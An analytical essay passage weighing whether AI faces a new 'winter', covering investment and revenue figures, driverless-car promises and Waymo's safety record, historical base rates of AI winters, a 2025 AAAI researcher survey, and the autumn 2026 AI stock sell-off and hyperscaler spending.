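Investment in AI did fall for two years, starting in 2022, the year of Marcus's article. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in AI companies at $91.9 billion worldwide that year, 26.7% less than in 2021, and reported a smaller fall in 2023. Interest rates were rising and start-ups of all kinds had trouble raising money, so the fall was weak evidence of disappointment with AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but total investment did not start to grow again until 2024.

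Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their most recent quarter, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Most of this spending is on construction rather than research, though it also pays for the computers on which researchers train models. An earlier reply to the pessimists, *AI Winter Sets In*, mentions observers who feared a loss of confidence because the laboratory DeepMind had cost Alphabet $570 million, an amount the five companies now spend on property and equipment in less than six hours.

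The number of researchers also seems to have grown. The NeurIPS conference, formerly NIPS, received about 4,900 papers in 2018 and about 21,600 in 2025. Researchers now write more papers each, so their number has probably not grown fourfold. In his six-month review, *AI winter* (2018), Piekniewski quoted a tweet in which François Chollet said that about a hundred times as many people worked on deep learning as in 2014, while progress was the slowest in five years. Piekniewski took the tweet as a sign of changing sentiment. He added that he had never claimed enthusiasm was already declining, since he expected it to outlast the progress that had caused it.

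Revenue from selling AI has grown the most. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion at the end of 2025 and reached about $50 billion in autumn 2026. It then stopped growing for two months, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* report.

On technical results, Piekniewski was wrong about where the training data would come from. Self-supervised pretraining turned ordinary text into training examples, and language models kept improving as developers enlarged them. He had come close to this idea when he proposed training a vision system to predict everything it would see next. The doubts about GPT-5 did not last long. Within about a year of its launch, models that explored unfamiliar games were solving most of them.

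Marcus's forecast is harder to score because it has no deadline. His condition has arguably been met, since models are still unreliable, as OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra showed. Yet investment has grown strongly since 2024, which suggests that customers and investors will tolerate more unreliability than he expected. He could still eventually be proved right, but a forecast without a deadline is of little use to an investor.

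### Driverless cars: the promises

The forecasters had a stronger case with driverless cars. Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* (2018) lists some of the promises. In 2015 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said a fully autonomous car would be on the road in 2018. General Motors was aiming for 2019 and Ford for 2021.

In April 2019 Musk told investors that in 2020 Tesla would have a million cars on the road that could drive without anyone paying attention, a promise that the roboticist Rodney Brooks discussed on his blog. Piekniewski pointed out that Tesla was raising money at the time. In *AI update, late 2019*, he predicted "exactly zero" fully autonomous Teslas in 2020, and most likely none until after 2023. This forecast, which gave a number and a date, was correct. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, Brooks still put the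 number of such cars at zero. Tesla began a small taxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car.

Piekniewski thought the worst blow to deep learning came in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her about six seconds before impact and classified her as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle. Piekniewski argued that a human driver would have avoided the obstacle first and identified it later. That is a fair criticism of the software, but Uber had also disabled the system's emergency braking to prevent erratic stops and was relying on the person behind the wheel to brake, so the death was partly due to a decision by its engineers.

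Companies then lost billions of dollars on self-driving cars. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen had backed, closed in October 2022. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were still a long way off. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise got further, and Brooks took three rides in its driverless cars in one evening in San Francisco in 2022. In October 2023 a car hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented safety information. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

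### Driverless cars: Waymo's record

Alphabet's Waymo also looked weak in 2018. Piekniewski cited reports that its cars had trouble with left turns and merging onto freeways, and a source who said that "the edge cases are endless". In February 2026 Waymo said it was providing about 400,000 driverless rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. It had begun taking passengers on freeways a few months earlier.

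In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo researchers compared the company's crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver with the number they estimated people would have had over the same distance on similar streets in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer in which a pedestrian was hurt. The company has an interest in the result, but it has to report its crashes to federal regulators, so outsiders can check many of the figures. The distance is too short to compare deaths. About 1.3 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so fewer than one death would be expected over this distance even with average human drivers.

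Critics usually object that Waymo has made the problem easier by choosing its cities, mapping their streets in detail and employing remote staff who can advise a car in ambiguous situations. The safety comparison partly accounts for this, because its human drivers used the same kinds of street in the same places. The objection is much stronger when Waymo is cited as evidence of general driving ability. In 2019 Musk was promising a car that could drive anywhere, whereas Waymo's cars need a prepared city.

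Waymo deals with distribution shift sensibly, by keeping its cars in familiar conditions and expanding gradually, much as the makers of the eye-disease software IDx-DR restricted it to certain patients. Unusual situations still cause trouble. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped in the street. The same month Waymo recalled its software after its cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped for children.

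The broken promises therefore did not lead to a general winter, although they ended several companies' projects. Investors could move their money from one application of AI to another. Levermore (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, compared forecasts that AI researchers made in 2016 with the progress since then. He judged that text generation and coding had advanced faster than the researchers expected, and game playing and robotics more slowly. Anyone who used driverless cars to measure progress in AI as a whole was therefore likely to underestimate it.

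### How much two or three winters can prove

Many forecasters also rely on history: AI booms have ended in winters before, so this one will too. Laplace's rule of succession gives an idea of how little so few cases can support. If *s* out of *n* similar trials have had a certain outcome, and nothing else is known, the rule estimates the probability of that outcome next time as

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

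The estimate depends heavily on how one counts booms and winters. Two booms that both ended in winters give 3/4. If Haigh is right that the 1970s were no winter for the field as a whole, only one of the two did, and the estimate falls to 1/2. Someone might also count the years before 2018 as a separate boom, which did not end when Piekniewski expected, and this lowers the estimate further to 2/5.

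The rule also assumes that the trials are alike, but the earlier episodes were not. In the 1970s a few laboratories lost military funding, partly because of a law passed during the Vietnam War. In 1987 cheaper computers destroyed the market for Lisp machines. Neither cause has much to do with learning from examples.

A better version of the historical argument is that AI winters share a mechanism, in which researchers promise too much, their funders notice, and the money stops. How well this fits the past depends on how common the overpromising was. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a review for the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Muehlhauser (2016) concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people commonly exaggerate even the hype of those years. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term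 possibility. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about useful expert systems.

He also found that the surviving forecasts come from a narrow set of people. About 70% of the forecasts in the collection he used came from the first AI researchers, a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, or people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The famous predictions of Simon and Minsky therefore can't be taken as a survey of what the field believed.

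Even so, there are good reasons to distrust any confident timetable, including a sceptic's. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that experts contradicted one another. The experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions that had already failed. The most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away.

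The mechanism also works differently now that AI has customers, which it hardly had in the 1970s. Companies today can lose their investors' confidence and still earn money from users. But they have also borrowed and promised far more than any laboratory did in the 1970s, and some depend on a single large customer.

### The AAAI survey

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which had hosted the 1984 panel under an earlier name, published a report on the future of AI research. AAAI (2025) has one chapter on general intelligence and another on the difference between how people see AI and what it can do. In a survey for the report, 76% of 475 respondents said scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI, according to TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist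 at Berkeley who contributed to the report, criticised companies for investing so heavily in scaling.

Sceptics can fairly cite this survey as evidence that many specialists doubt the present approach. It is weaker evidence that AGI is far off, because the question was about scaling current methods. A researcher could answer "unlikely" and still expect someone to find the missing method within a few years. It is also unclear what counts as scaling. Much of the progress since the survey has come from reinforcement learning and better software for managing a model's memory, which some respondents might have considered new methods and others an extension of current ones.

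Two thirds of the respondents worked at universities, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. These respondents have less financial interest in the success of large models than company researchers do, but most cannot afford to train such models, which may make other approaches look more attractive to them.

The survey is most relevant to investment. If the 76% are right, companies building ever larger data centres in the hope of AGI will be disappointed, unless somebody finds better methods that need the same computers or customers buy enough of the AI that already exists.

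### The sell-off of autumn 2026

Bank of America surveys fund managers each month. A manager is "overweight" in technology if the fund holds more technology shares than its benchmark does, and the net share is the percentage of managers who are overweight minus the percentage who are underweight. Mint reports that the net share fell from 37% to 12% between October and November 2026, the steepest monthly fall since June 2006. A record net 38% said that companies were overinvesting in AI, and 52% of managers expected at least one of the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres, to announce a cut in capital spending within six months.

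The bank's strategist Michael Hartnett declared the euphoria over, but the managers were not behaving as if they expected a general crash. More of them were still overweight in technology than underweight, and they had reduced their cash holdings. Only about 3% expected a recession in the next year. The survey covered 169 people and measured what they thought other companies would do.

By the time of the survey, chip shares had lost 27% since early October. Alphabet fell 12.6% in one day after its results in late October, the worst day in its history, according to *Alphabet Aktie, Amazon Aktie, Microsoft Aktie* (2026), an article on a German site for investors. Its cloud business was booming, but advertising and search had grown more slowly. Good news often didn't lift share prices. Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reports that the server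 maker Dell fell 7.2% after raising its forecasts for the third time in a year.

On 4 December the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's revenue had stalled. The company had ended November nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter, largely because users were unimpressed by GPT-6.2. Chip shares fell again, and Nvidia lost 7.8%. But Nvidia was also expected to miss the deadline for its quarterly report, and senators had just questioned its chief executive about the suspected diversion of its chips, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Ten-year government bonds were also paying about 5%, and high interest rates reduce what investors will pay for profits in the distant future.

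A single day's share price reveals little about a company's technology. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November, in the largest public offering ever. Its shares were trading well below the offer price of $83 on 25 November and 45% above it by 3 December, though its technology is unlikely to have changed that much in eight days.

### Cuts in spending so far

A winter requires companies to stop spending, and by early December they had mostly continued. *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia* (Chen, 2026) reports that the five largest cloud operators spent $181.5 billion in the June quarter. PYMNTS gives a figure of $230.4 billion for the latest quarter, which is a rise of 27% in three months if it counted the same companies in the same way. International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026) reports that Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion in 2026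 and that Alphabet expects its spending to rise "significantly" again in 2027.

Microsoft lowered its forecast for capital spending in 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion. This is the clearest cut by a large American company, but it was less than 3% and seems to have been a delay. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reports in *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026) that some contracts for computing capacity slipped into the first half of 2027, when Microsoft expects its spending to speed up. ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026) attributes the delays to construction problems at neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.

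The slowdown may be larger in China. One source told Reuters that Tencent's overall spending would fall in 2027, and Alibaba's chief executive said the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. But Mint's *China’s AI race* links the companies' change of plans to American restrictions on their access to Nvidia chips, including chips they rent abroad. The companies may therefore be cutting back because they cannot get the computers they want, rather than because they have lost faith in them.

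The neoclouds are the most likely to be forced to make cuts, because many of them build with borrowed money. By late November investors were demanding a yield of almost 18% on CoreWeave bonds due in 2031. A data centre would have to be extremely profitable to justify borrowing at that rate. Nebius, a competitor, still plans to spend $40 to $45 billion in 2027. MarketBeat's *Nebius Group Maps Out Financing for $45 Billion AI Buildout* reports that Nebius expects customers to pay $17 to $20 billion of this in advance, and hopes to borrow another $10 to $15 billion against its deals with Microsoft and Meta. Nebius would have to find the remaining $5 to $18 billion elsewhere.

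In a PYMNTS survey of 180 senior technology executives at large American companies, 73% expected to raise their AI budgets over the next year and none planned a cut, but the survey ran between May and July, before the sell-off. Thoelcke (2026), in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*, points out that in November analysts were trimming their forecasts of AI spending while companies that rent out chips said customers were queuing for years ahead. Both can be true if the shortage of capacity is real now and investors are worried about the future.

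### Whether the spending can pay off

A rough calculation shows why they worry. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together expect to spend more than $720 billion in 2026. If what they buy lasts five years on average, it has to bring in $144 billion a year to recover its cost, before electricity, staff or any profit. The figure is lower in practice, because buildings last longer than chips and some of the money is not for AI. But the companies will also have to recover what they spend in 2027.

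Some of the revenue is arriving. Amazon's cloud business grew 39% to $46 billion in the third quarter, nearly $13 billion more than a year earlier, though AI accounts for only part of that increase. Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, grew 48%. Still, the five companies in PYMNTS's count together spent $31.8 billion more in their latest quarter than their operations brought in, and only Microsoft covered its spending from its cash flow.

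OpenAI is more exposed. It has agreed to buy about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over four years, this would be almost $190 billion a year, nearly four times its present revenue. The company says it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, so it is not about to run out of money. But Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff* reports that the company has cut the target for its latest funding round from at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. Oracle and Nvidia count on OpenAI as a major customer, so its difficulties could spread to them. NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall?* cautions that slower growth at one customer does not necessarily mean fewer chip orders across the industry.

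Some on Wall Street do not share these worries. In November Morgan Stanley's strategists said AI spending could make 2027 a year to take risks, and Goldman Sachs expected the S&P 500 index of American shares to rise 17% in twelve months. Both banks benefit from active markets, and neither forecast is mainly about what AI can do.

### Doubt about returns and doubt about capability

The economist Paul Krugman calls AI a remarkable technology but doubts that the companies funding it will capture enough of the benefit. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model does a job worth $100 to a customer and costs $10 to run. A company with no competitors might charge $80. If a second company offers an equally good model, each has a reason to undercut the other until the price is close to $10. The customer then keeps almost all the benefit, and neither company earns back what it spent on training and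 data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic have already lowered the prices of some models, and Chinese competitors are adding to the pressure.

Such a failure would be a disaster for investors and possibly many other people. Krugman thinks that if an AI bubble burst, it would almost surely cause a recession, probably worse than the one after the dot-com boom, with a slow recovery. But a failure of this kind would not show that learning from examples had reached a limit. The internet continued to spread after the crash of 2000, although many of the companies that had built it were gone.

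Wells Stringham, a consultant who helps companies adopt AI, makes a similar distinction in *Investor skepticism won’t end the AI era. It will fix it* (2026). He sees many companies buying chatbot licences without a plan for using them, and regards investors' doubts as a healthy correction. He has services to sell, but his complaint about how companies use the technology is plausible.

The technical and financial doubts are partly linked, though. David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital has argued that only AGI could justify the investments proposed for the coming decade. If he is right, those investments would not be justified if the technology stalled well below AGI. The technology analyst Benedict Evans disagrees, arguing that generative AI can justify large investments by changing advertising, search and software, without anything like AGI. He points out that the oil and gas industry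 spends about $600 billion a year. His comparison shows that the world can afford such sums, but oil companies have long had customers who cannot do without their product.

Before the sell-off, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, described how a technical stall could cause a crash. He said there was a clear possibility that researchers would run into an unforeseen difficulty they couldn't solve quickly. Many of those investing trillions expect progress to continue at about the present pace, so even a pause of a few years could ruin them. But Bengio thought a stall was unlikely.

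The events of autumn 2026 do not fit his scenario well. GPT-6.2 Astra did better than GPT-6 Astra on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, but customers received it coolly. OpenAI's revenue stopped growing while its models continued to improve on that test, so either customers had little use for the improvement or they could get something as good elsewhere.
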